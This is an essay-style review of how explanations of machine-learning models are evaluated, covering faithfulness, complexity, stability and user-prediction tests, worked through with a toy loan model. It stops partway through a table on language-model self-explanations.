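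They had good reason to treat these results as secondary, because the pointing game score depends on the network as well as on the explanation. If a network classifies a photograph as a car partly because it shows a road, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, but the pointing game counts it as a miss.

Wang and Wang demonstrated this with a linear model that classifies handwritten digits. Anyone can read the correct explanation of such a model from its weights. They changed the weights for a single pixel in the top left corner so that it added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The classifications did not change, so the accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. The explanation was exactly right before and after the change, but its score in the pointing game fell from 100 per cent to zero.

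In another experiment, researchers altered photographs so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and an untrained network then classified 99.96 per cent of them correctly. A faithful saliency map for that network need not highlight the objects.

Mosaics reduce the problem. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from a target class such as cats. If the network can tell the classes apart, most of the evidence for "cat" should lie in the two cat photographs. This allows a program to calculate the usual scores for a classifier:

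- Precision is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the target photographs.
- Recall is the share of the attribution on the target photographs that is positive.
- Specificity is the share of the attribution on the other photographs that is negative.

Suppose a map puts 6 units of positive attribution and 4 units of negative attribution on the cats, and 2 positive units on the cars. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6.

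No method did well on every score. One had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because it produced hardly any negative attributions. On mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best average specificity with the larger of the two networks was below 0.6, where random guessing gives about 0.5. The precision score is also easy to game, since a map that highlights only one pixel in a cat photograph scores 1.

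A low score can still come from either a poor explanation or a network that can't tell the classes apart. Precision was much lower on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog than on mosaics of cats and sports cars. If the network confuses the breeds, even an accurate explanation may highlight the wrong photographs, so Fresz and colleagues advise reading the scores alongside the network's accuracy.

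Evaluators can create synthetic data in which they choose the features that matter, so they know what a correct explanation should highlight. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe such benchmarks, including brain scans with artificial lesions, in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue for these benchmarks because they think removal tests reward explanations for highlighting the wrong features.

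Their argument concerns features that help a model without being related to what it predicts. Suppose a disease is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. In the simplest mathematical case, a measurement X₁ equals the target Y minus a nuisance variable X₂, and the model recovers Y by adding X₁ and X₂. Removing X₂ makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that gives X₂ half the credit passes a removal test. But X₂ is statistically independent of Y, so a benchmark that counts only features associated with the target would mark the same explanation wrong.

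Haufe and colleagues are right that a doctor could mistake age for a risk factor. But the model does use age in its calculation, so the removal test is a reasonable way to measure faithfulness. A developer deciding which inputs to drop needs that measurement, but a doctor looking for causes of disease needs a different kind of test. The researchers also point out that no benchmark covers every realistic situation. Planted data is therefore more useful for finding bad methods than for confirming that a method is good.

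### Randomising the model

A saliency map that stays the same whatever a network has learned can't be an explanation of that network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a test. A program replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, produces a new map and compares it with the original. The saliency method fails if the map barely changes. The program can randomise all the weights at once, the layers one after another, or a single layer while leaving the others alone.

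The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why a sound method should pass. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. A second version of the test compares maps from a network trained on real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that didn't depend on the network's parameters or its training data. The review notes that such methods had done well on other metrics.

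*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much can be concluded from the failure, because the result depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore made images containing two objects and trained networks to classify only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those for a random network. The plain gradient method also passed, so the researchers saw no reason in this test to prefer either method.

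Passing is also weak evidence. A faulty method could have produced explanation B by calculating the correct shares and then assigning them in reverse order. Its output would still change when the program shuffles the loan model's weights, so it would pass despite being wrong about every feature. A method that outputs random noise would also pass, because its output is different every time. Running the method twice on the unchanged model would reveal the noise, but not the reversed shares.

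### How far the metrics agree

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared 14 computational metrics, six of which measured faithfulness. They applied the metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy methods that ignored the network: random noise, the edges in the image, and the same central blob for every image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

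Kendall's τ measured the agreement between metrics by comparing their rankings of the methods pair by pair. It is 1 if both rankings put every pair of methods in the same order, and −1 if every pair is reversed. No two faithfulness metrics agreed significantly for all three networks. The two that agreed most on ImageNet were faithfulness correlation and a similar metric that correlates the attributions with drops in the output. Their τ was 0.82 with one network and 0.73 with the other, so they put roughly nine in ten pairs of methods in the same order.

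Other pairs of metrics conflicted. One metric checks whether the output keeps rising as a program adds features from the least to the most important. With white as the replacement colour, its τ with the deletion test was −0.67, which means the two metrics ranked about five out of six pairs in opposite orders.

The dummies tested the metrics themselves, since a good faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom. None of the six metrics did so for every network. The deletion test and a version of it that removes square patches both ranked random noise highly for one of the networks. Another metric ranked the central blob best on one set of images and worst on the other. A high rank for the blob counts less against a metric than a high rank for noise, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, where the blob will often cover it by chance.

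Fresz and colleagues tested whether their mosaic scores rank methods the same way on different images. They used Krippendorff's α, a statistic from psychology that measures agreement between raters, and treated each image as a rater. An α of 1 means that all the images produce the same ranking, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. For precision with the larger network, α was 0.88 on the mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on those from all ImageNet classes. With the smaller network it stayed below 0.6. α measures only reliability, so a score with a high α could still measure something other than faithfulness.

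Researchers who use perturbation tests, such as deletion, have some answers to these criticisms. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a test without people can credit an explanation for finding evidence that people would not expect, such as the road behind the car. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried black pixels, blurring, noise and other replacement values across ten saliency methods and reported that the trends stayed the same.

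Stassin and colleagues found something similar for only one metric. The rankings from the test that removes patches hardly depended on the replacement colour, with τ always above 0.85. For the other metrics τ was lower, in some cases below 0.2. The two findings are compatible if changing the colour preserves the broad pattern but reorders individual methods. That is acceptable for separating good methods from poor ones, but a claim that one method narrowly beats another needs to hold for several replacement values.

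Elisha and colleagues also think standard tests often measure the wrong thing. A user may want to know why a network classified an image as "sports car" rather than "convertible", but the deletion test measures the probability of only one class. They propose removing the salient pixels in steps and recording the difference between the two classes' probabilities. Some of the disagreement between metrics may therefore be legitimate, because the metrics measure different things.

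The disagreement also lets developers choose the metric that favours their own method. Haufe and colleagues cite a warning that this can make a method look especially faithful. Evaluators can guard against it by fixing the metrics, the replacement values and the subset size before running any comparison, and by including a random map. If the random map beats a real method on a metric, the evaluator shouldn't use that metric to rank the others.

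### Testing what a language model writes about its own answer

The deletion test needs a number for every feature, and a written explanation doesn't supply one. An evaluator can instead change a detail in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it when the answer changes. Suppose a lender has a language model read applications, make a decision and write its reasons. The test then has four steps:

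1. Record the model's decision on the original application.
2. Change one detail, such as the applicant's occupation, and run the model again.
3. Keep the cases in which the decision changed.
4. Check whether the new explanation gives the changed detail as a reason.

The score is the share of decision-altering changes for which the explanation gives the relevant detail. If 200 changes alter 40 decisions, and the explanation gives the relevant detail in 26 of those 40 cases, the score is 0.65. The other 14 cases are worth checking, because the explanation leaves out something that apparently affected the decision.

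Some of those changes may be accidental, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the decision on an unchanged application flips 5 per cent of the time, about 10 of the 40 changes would have happened anyway. The evaluator should run each version several times and keep only the cases where the difference is consistent.

The test can also miss reasons that matter. In the loan example, the applicant might still get the loan after losing any single feature, even income, so changing one detail at a time would leave the test with nothing to score. Evaluators can avoid this by changing several details together or, if the system provides it, by recording the probability the model gives each answer.

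A high score can be as misleading as a low one. An explanation that lists every detail in the application as a reason will always include the one that changed, so it scores 1 even though it is uninformative. Evaluators can add an explanation like this as a dummy to test whether the scoring rewards uninformative explanations. In a second check, the evaluator works in the opposite direction, changing details that the explanation gives as reasons and seeing whether the model's output changes.

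The replacement problem also arises with text. Changing "surgeon" to "cleaner" while leaving the salary alone produces an application that rarely occurs, and the model may react to the mismatch rather than to the occupation. The test also covers only the details that the evaluator thinks to change. If spelling mistakes make refusal more likely but the evaluator never edits the spelling, the test will not show that the explanations omit this factor.

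## Computing how simple and stable an explanation is

Explanations can be faithful to a model and still be unusable, for example if they list eighty features or give two nearly identical loan applicants very different reasons. Evaluators have scores for both problems. Most of these scores use only the numbers in the explanations, without checking them against the model, so they can't show that an explanation is correct.

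### Scores for concentration

Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity as entropy. A program takes the size of each attribution, ignoring its sign, and divides it by the total, which gives each of the d features a share p. Then

complexity = − (p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_d ln p_d)

The score is 0 if one feature has all the credit and reaches its maximum, ln d, if all d features share the credit equally. Explanation A scores 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 1.39 for four features.

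Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measure sparseness instead. They use the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If p(k) is the k-th smallest share, then

sparseness = 1 − 2 × the sum over k of p(k) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

The score is 0 when all features share the credit equally, and a higher score means that fewer features have most of the credit. One of their examples is loan approval, where customers, data scientists and regulators all want the reason for a decision in simple terms.

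Munoz and colleagues propose two more scores of this kind. Importance spread measures how far the shares P are from equal shares U, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

spread = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(U, M), where M is the average of P and U

KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all features. Alpha-feature importance is the smallest fraction of the features that covers at least a fraction α of the total importance. Munoz and colleagues designed both scores for a model's importances over a whole data set, but the same calculations work for a single explanation.

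| Explanation | Shares (income, record, savings, account) | Entropy | Gini index | Spread | Features needed at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| B (reversed) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| Lopsided | 0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 1 of 4 (0.25) |
| Equal | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 (1) |

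A and B have the same scores because none of the formulas depends on which feature has which share. At α = 0.8, for instance, the two largest shares in either explanation add up to 0.7, so both need a third feature. The lopsided explanation is misleading but scores better than the correct one on every formula.

The best possible score also depends on the number of features. Chalasani and colleagues state that the Gini index is 1 when a single feature has all the credit, but their formula gives 1 − 1/d for d features, which is 0.75 for the loan model's four. The highest possible spread with four features is about 0.55. Scores for models with four features and a hundred features are therefore not comparable.

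Scores can also differ because of the software used to compute them. Holistic AI's source code for its feature-importance plots calls a standard function that returns the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which would turn A's 0.04 into 0.20.

All these scores are based on the assumption that people find concentrated explanations easier to understand. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes this assumption in terms of mental effort, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) relies on it when it uses the Gini index to score saliency maps. But *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that entropy may not match how people think of complexity. For example, 500 equally bright pixels have the same entropy whether they form one patch or are scattered across the photograph.

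*What Makes a Good Explanation?* also describes effective complexity, an alternative by An-phi Nguyen and María Rodríguez Martínez. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that a program must keep for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. In a simplified version for the loan model, the program sets the other features to "no" and allows the score to fall by up to 3 points. Explanation A then needs two features, and explanation B needs all four. Effective complexity differs between the two explanations because it depends on the model's output, so it partly measures faithfulness.

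### Sensitivity to small changes

Sensitivity scores compare the explanation of one input with the explanations of its neighbours. Bhatt and colleagues count an input as a neighbour if it lies within a chosen distance and the model gives it the same output. If g(x) is the explanation of input x, and D is a distance between explanations, then

average sensitivity = the average of D(g(x), g(z)) over the neighbours z

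max sensitivity = the largest D(g(x), g(z)) among the neighbours z

The average can give likelier neighbours more weight.

The loan applicant with four "yes" answers has four neighbours who each lack one feature, and the model approves them all. Suppose a method correctly divides each applicant's score among the features that person has. The neighbour without a long-held account gets shares of 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 and 0, and their absolute differences from A add up to 0.2. For the neighbours without savings, a clean record or income, the totals are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average sensitivity is therefore 0.5 and the max sensitivity is 0.8.

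These values don't indicate a fault, since an applicant without an income has different reasons for approval. A method that always reverses the correct shares gets the same two scores. A method that gives every applicant explanation B scores 0 on both, the best possible result.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that a "vacuous constant explanation" has the lowest sensitivity. They also note that an explanation may be sensitive because the model is. They therefore reduce sensitivity only while the explanation stays faithful. They check faithfulness with infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change.

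Yeh and colleagues smoothed explanations by averaging them over slightly altered copies of the input. On images of handwritten digits, this cut the plain gradient method's max sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, max sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity hardly changed (0.25 to 0.24). The ImageNet explanation with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, had the highest max sensitivity, 1.33. They had designed that explanation to minimise infidelity, so its low infidelity is unsurprising, but it shows that a very sensitive explanation can predict the model's behaviour well.

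*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from the smoothing results that the conflict is between fidelity at one input and fidelity averaged over the surrounding inputs, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. Fidelity at the one input matters more for someone refused a loan.

Averaging can also make an explanation harder to read. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations that each assign all the credit to a different feature. Both have an entropy of 0, but their average splits the credit equally and has the maximum entropy for two features.

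For images, a program can't try every neighbour, so it samples some and keeps the largest difference it finds. Taking more samples can raise that maximum but not lower it. A max-sensitivity score is therefore hard to interpret without the radius and the number of samples.

### Consistency across a whole data set

Munoz and colleagues also compare explanations across all the cases in a data set, including cases that are not neighbours. For rank consistency, a program ranks the features in every explanation and finds each feature's most common rank. The score for feature j is

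Cⱼ = 1 − (average distance from the most common rank) ÷ (highest rank − lowest rank)

The overall score is the average over all features.

In the correct explanations for the loan applicant and the four neighbours, income ranks first in four cases and last in the one where the applicant lacks it. Its average distance is 0.6 and its range is 3, so it scores 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. The bank account ranks third three times and fourth twice, so it scores 1 − 0.4/1, or 0.6. The bank account scores lower than income even though it never moves by more than one place, because dividing by the range cancels out the size of the movement.

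Importance stability uses the shares themselves. If μⱼ is feature j's average share and Vⱼ is the variance of its share across cases, then

Sⱼ = 1 − Vⱼ ÷ (μⱼ (1 − μⱼ))

The divisor is the largest variance possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that average. The overall score is again the average over features. For the same five applicants, the correct explanations score 0.90.

Suppose a faulty method gives all five applicants explanation B, which is wrong for every one of them. No share changes from one applicant to the next, so every variance is 0 and the method gets a perfect importance stability of 1. That is higher than the score of the method that explains all five correctly.

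Rank consistency is undefined in this case because the average distance and the range are both 0, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. Holistic AI's reference page for the score gives no rule for this, so evaluators need to set one. The natural choice is 1, because a feature that changes rank in only one of M cases scores 1 − 1/M, which approaches 1 as M grows. A value of 0 would give the most stable features the worst score, and leaving them out would mean averaging only the features whose ranks change. With a value of 1, the faulty method gets a perfect score on this measure too.

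Importance stability also cannot be computed if an explanation always puts all the credit on one feature, because every divisor is then 0. *metrics.feature importance*, part of the documentation for the benchmarking tool XAIB, describes a constant explanation of this kind as the best case for the entropy score.

A constant explanation can be correct. The loan model's weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are the same for every applicant and describe the model exactly. They describe how the score responds to each feature, while A describes what each feature contributed for one applicant. Wang and Wang argue that a metric can fairly evaluate an explanation only if the two are designed for compatible goals. A stability score would favour the weights over A because they are constant, which doesn't make them more correct.

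Sources also define "stability" differently. In Munoz and colleagues' definition, a high score means that importances stay the same. In a blog post about an earlier version of the work, Holistic AI says the opposite, that a low score means similar importance throughout. In the company's software documentation, *Stability Metrics*, a high score again means consistency, but the formula is different and based on the density of the importance vectors. An evaluator can check the direction of any such score by running it on identical explanations.

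### How well simple rules imitate the model

For surrogate fidelity, Munoz and colleagues use a decision tree three levels deep. For classification, the score is again the share of matching outputs. For a numerical output y and a surrogate output s, it is

fidelity = 1 − the average of |y − s| ÷ max(|y|, |s|)

A three-level tree can match the loan model on 15 of the 16 possible combinations of features, for a fidelity of 0.94. It splits on income first, then approves applicants with an income who also have either a clean record or savings. The only combination it gets wrong is an applicant who has everything except an income.

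A lopsided data set can inflate the fidelity score. If a lender refuses 90 per cent of applicants, a tree that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 0.9 but explains nothing. Evaluators should therefore compare the score with the one obtained by always giving the most common output.

### What Munoz and colleagues ranked

Munoz and colleagues calculated their scores for a regression model, a small neural network and two models that combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). They used two public data sets. The models classified people by income on Adult, a set of census records, and predicted a crime rate on US-Crime.

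The researchers measured the overall importance of each feature by shuffling one feature at a time and recording the loss in performance. They used SHAP for individual cases. Each cell below gives the result for Adult, then for US-Crime.

| Score | Random forest | XGBoost | Regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance spread (higher = more concentrated) | 0.728 / 0.723 | 0.755 / 0.700 | 0.697 / 0.671 | 0.630 / 0.342 |
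| Alpha-feature importance, α = 0.8 (lower = fewer features) | 0.125 / 0.089 | 0.083 / 0.129 | 0.125 / 0.158 | 0.208 / 0.485 |
| "Rank consistency" (lower = steadier) | 0.148 / 0.207 | 0.175 / 0.134 | 0.149 / 0.165 | 0.153 / 0.281 |
| "Importance stability" (lower = steadier) | 0.098 / 0.023 | 0.112 / 0.018 | 0.082 / 0.011 | 0.068 / 0.011 |
| Surrogate fidelity (higher = closer match) | 0.856 / 0.763 | 0.876 / 0.770 | 0.895 / 0.674 | 0.865 / 0.480 |

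The two scores in quotation marks run opposite to their definitions. Munoz and colleagues mark 0 as the ideal value in their tables and describe XGBoost, which has the highest figures on the Adult dataset, as the least stable model. The figures are probably the ratios before the formula subtracts them from 1.

No model was best on every measure. On Adult, XGBoost was the most accurate and used the fewest features, but its feature importances varied most from person to person. On US-Crime, the neural network needed nearly half the features, and the tree approximated it worst. Its importance shares were as stable as the regression model's, but its ranks were the least stable, probably because tiny changes can reorder features when many have similar shares.

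A weak model can also get a good score. Munoz and colleagues measure how much accuracy is lost by using the tree instead of the original model, and they give a perfect score of 0 whenever the tree's error is no larger than the original's. On US-Crime, the neural network scored 0 because it predicted badly, with the largest error of the four models, and the tree did no worse.

The small differences deserve little weight because each result is a single figure with no margin of error. Scores of 0.148 and 0.149, for example, are effectively tied. The text and tables are also inconsistent in places. On US-Crime, the text gives 67.4 per cent for how consistently the regression model's surrogate uses the same features, but the table lists that score as 0.338 and surrogate fidelity as 0.674.

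### An easy model or a good explanation

Munoz and colleagues say they want to compare models rather than explanation methods. Their scores are better suited to that purpose, but a score can reflect either the model or the explanation method. For example, a high importance spread may mean that the model relies on a few features, or that the explanation method has left out the rest.

An evaluator can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the explanation method by changing one at a time. Chalasani and colleagues used the same explanation method on models trained normally and models trained adversarially. Adversarial training slightly alters each training example in the way that most increases the model's error. On standard image sets, it produced much sparser explanations with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. For a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not, several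 features that mattered greatly after normal training had almost no effect after adversarial training. These differences came from the models, so they don't show whether the explanation method is good.

Comparing explanation methods on the same model shows which method gives shorter or more stable explanations. The evaluator still needs a faithfulness test to find out whether the shorter explanation is also right, because a method can produce a shorter explanation by leaving out features that matter.

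### Where these scores are useful

The scores work well for choosing between models of similar accuracy. On US-Crime, the random forest and XGBoost had almost the same error (0.141 and 0.138), but 8.9 per cent of the features covered 80 per cent of the importance in the random forest, compared with 12.9 per cent in XGBoost. A team that has to explain predictions in writing might reasonably prefer the random forest, provided the importances are accurate for both models.

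They can also catch explanations so long that nobody will read them. The neural network's 48.5 per cent on US-Crime is 49 features if the data set has 101, a total that fits all four published fractions. The open-source tool Shapash includes a similar check, which Shapash's *Building confidence on explainability methods* describes as testing whether a few features drive the model. If they don't, a list of the top five reasons will leave out much of what mattered, and the evaluator has to accept a longer explanation, choose another form or simplify the model.

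Munoz and colleagues suggest monitoring surrogate fidelity, among other scores, after a model is released, because a shift may be an early sign that the data or the model's behaviour has changed. Some scores, however, don't reflect every change in behaviour. If an update reversed the loan model's weights, so that the bank account counted for 4 points and income for 1, the decision would change for 4 of the 16 combinations of features, but the entropy and alpha scores for the applicant with four "yes" answers would stay the same.

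A new tree fitted to the updated model could also hide the change, because it would imitate the new weights just as closely. If the lender keeps the old tree and compares it with the updated model, agreement falls from 15 combinations to 11. Recording each feature's importance separately would show which weights had changed.

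## Testing whether users can predict the model

An explanation can score well on faithfulness and simplicity without teaching users anything about the model. Forward simulation tests what users have learned by asking them to predict the model's outputs on new cases.

### How to run the test

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its explanations teach loan officers how the model decides.

1. The evaluator explains the task and checks that the officers have understood it. They must predict the model's decision, even if they would decide differently themselves.
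2. In the training trials, officers see applicants one at a time, predict each decision and then learn what the model decided. One group also sees an explanation of each decision, while a control group sees the same applicants and decisions without explanations.
3. In the test trials, both groups see new applicants without the decision, the explanation or any feedback. They have to answer "approve" or "reject" every time.
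4. The evaluator compares the groups' scores with each other and with chance.

People can learn a lot from examples alone, so without the control group the lender couldn't tell whether the explanations had added anything. Officers have to answer every time. If they could skip the hard cases, an explanation that covers only a few easy applicants would look better than it is.

The test should contain equal numbers of approvals and rejections, so that an officer who always answers "reject" scores 50 per cent, no better than guessing at random. Random guessing gets 12 or more out of 16 right about 4 per cent of the time, so an individual officer needs at least 12 to beat chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

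### Choosing applicants that separate beliefs

The loan model approves seven of the 16 possible applicants, so always answering "reject" gets nine right.

Now suppose an officer knows that approval takes 6 points out of 10 but has learned the reversed weights from explanation B. The officer still predicts 12 of the 16 decisions correctly. That is enough to beat a coin-tosser, although the officer is wrong about every feature. A and B lead to different predictions for only four applicants:

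| Applicant has only | Points in the model | Decision | Points according to B | Prediction from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and clean record | 7 | Approve | 3 | Reject |
| Income and savings | 6 | Approve | 4 | Reject |
| Clean record and account | 4 | Reject | 6 | Approve |
| Savings and account | 3 | Reject | 7 | Approve |

Of the 16 applicants, only these four can show which explanation an officer has learned from, but a test limited to them misses other mistakes. An officer who read the lopsided explanation, which gives income a share of 0.94, might conclude that the model approves everybody with an income, and would still get all four right. Adding two applicants exposes the mistake. The model rejects one, who has an income and an account, and approves the other, who has everything except an income.

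| What the officer does | Right out of all 16 | Right out of the 4 | Right out of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A's shares as weights | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Approves anyone with three or more "yes" answers | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Approves anyone with an income | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses B's shares as weights | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Always answers "reject" | 9 | 2 | 3 |

Counting "yes" answers requires no knowledge of the weights, yet over all 16 applicants it predicts the model more accurately than the officer who studied B does. Evaluators should therefore list the mistakes and shortcuts they expect, work out what a user relying on each would predict, and choose cases where those predictions differ.

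The lender can use the other ten applicants for training. On those ten, the model's decisions fit A, B and the counting rule equally well, so officers can't tell from the feedback which of the three is right. If the group that saw A does better on the six test applicants, the feedback is unlikely to be the reason.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, users see an input and the model's output, then predict the output after a stated change to the input. The explanation of the original output can stay on screen, so the test depends less on memory.

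Choosing the changes takes as much care as choosing the applicants. If the officer starts with the applicant who has all four features, taking away any one of them leaves at least 6 points, so "still approved" is always the right answer. A better test starts with two other approved applicants. One has every feature except the account (9 points) and stays approved after losing either the clean record or the savings. The other has every feature except an income (6 points) and is rejected after losing either of the same two features. Half the decisions change, and an officer who uses B's weights gets all four questions wrong.

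### When the explanation gives away the answer

If users see an explanation of the same case they have to predict, they may read the answer from it, a problem called leakage. Suppose a loan officer sees "income 4, repayment record 3" beside a new application. The officer can add up the points and answer "approve" without learning how the model treats other applicants. A counterfactual explanation leaks the answer even more directly, since "with a clean repayment record you would have been approved" reveals that the model rejected the applicant.

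Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out a weakness in Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal for forward simulation. Users predict the model's output from the input and its explanation together, but the explanation can reveal the output. LIME's explanations, for example, can include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction. A high score in such a study may only show that users found the output in the explanation.

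Keeping explanations out of the test trials prevents this kind of leakage but makes the test harder. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from 16 examples. A low score can therefore mean that people understood an explanation when they read it but couldn't remember it later. Whether that matters depends on whether users will see explanations while they work.

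### When users already know the answer

If a model is usually right, users who know the subject can also predict most of its outputs without understanding how it works. One model in Hase and Bansal's study was about 83 per cent accurate, so someone who always gave the correct answer would have predicted about 83 per cent of its outputs. Hase and Bansal prevented this by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each class, which cut that person's score to 50 per cent. But because the model was wrong in half the test cases, far more often than usual, the scores don't show how well people would predict it in ordinary use.

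Another solution is to invent a subject nobody knows about. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked people about the food preferences and medicines of aliens. Each question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't apply knowledge from one question to the next.

A lender testing real loan officers can't remove their experience. Most officers would expect income to matter more than the age of a bank account, which favours A over B before anyone reads an explanation. A control group without explanations shows how well officers can predict the model from that expectation alone.

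### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students completed 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions, split almost evenly between forward and counterfactual simulation.

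In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the effect of a change to the input before and after seeing an explanation of the original output.

LIME shows the weights of a few features near one input. Anchor gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same. The prototype method compares the input with a typical case, and the decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The composite combines all four. Each figure below is the change in users' accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points. The last two columns contain the same predictions as the first two, grouped differently.

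| Method | Movie reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, about one would be significant by chance even if no method helped, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The margins of error were also wide, between ±8 and ±13 points. The study is therefore weak evidence for LIME and the prototype method, and it doesn't show that the others fail.

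Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, reasoning that nothing else differed between the two rounds. But the students had more practice by the second round, and in the forward test they had studied the examples twice. A control group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

One failure suggests why an explanation may not help with prediction. The model classified a movie review as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The altered review said "teary" instead, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict the output without that word. After seeing the various explanations, students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13 to this question.

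The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. These ratings didn't predict their accuracy. For the movie reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The composite was among the highest-rated methods on both tasks, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy on either.

### Checking an output instead of predicting it

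Narayanan and colleagues used an easier task called verification. Their participants saw an input, a set of rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The right answer was "yes" half the time. This wasn't forward simulation, because participants saw the output. The researchers wrote the rules themselves.

Of the 600 people recruited online, 452 answered enough practice questions correctly to be included. Each extra line of explanation slowed people by 3.8 seconds in the food experiment and 3.3 seconds in the medicine experiment, so a 10-line explanation took them roughly half a minute longer than a 2-line one. Longer explanations also lowered satisfaction but hardly changed accuracy.

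Accuracy stayed stable because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed and the practice questions had already removed many of the people who made mistakes. If the researchers had recorded only accuracy, they would have concluded that length barely matters, so prediction tests should also record response time.

The study also found that people took 12 to 15 seconds longer when an explanation named a new concept and then referred to it by name than when it spelled the concept out wherever it occurred. The researchers had expected the named version to be quicker. Counting features or lines wouldn't predict this delay.

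Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added forward and counterfactual questions in a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Newly defined concepts again affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was similar across all three tasks. Participants could see the rules while answering, so the study measured how easily they could apply an explanation rather than what they remembered about a model. As before, the rules didn't come from a real model. The results are useful for choosing a format, but they can't show that an explanation method teaches people how a particular model behaves.

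### What newer studies add

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies, 25 of which measured understanding objectively, for instance by forward simulation. Explanations improved how well people felt they understood the model, but had mixed effects on how well they actually understood it.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found the same gap for written explanations. They asked 28 volunteers to predict the answers of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The volunteers saw a general-knowledge yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

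With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. It is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.6 points if the answers were independent. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, but the evidence from the human volunteers is too weak to support that. The clearer result is that explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

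The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions:

| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces "all" with "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
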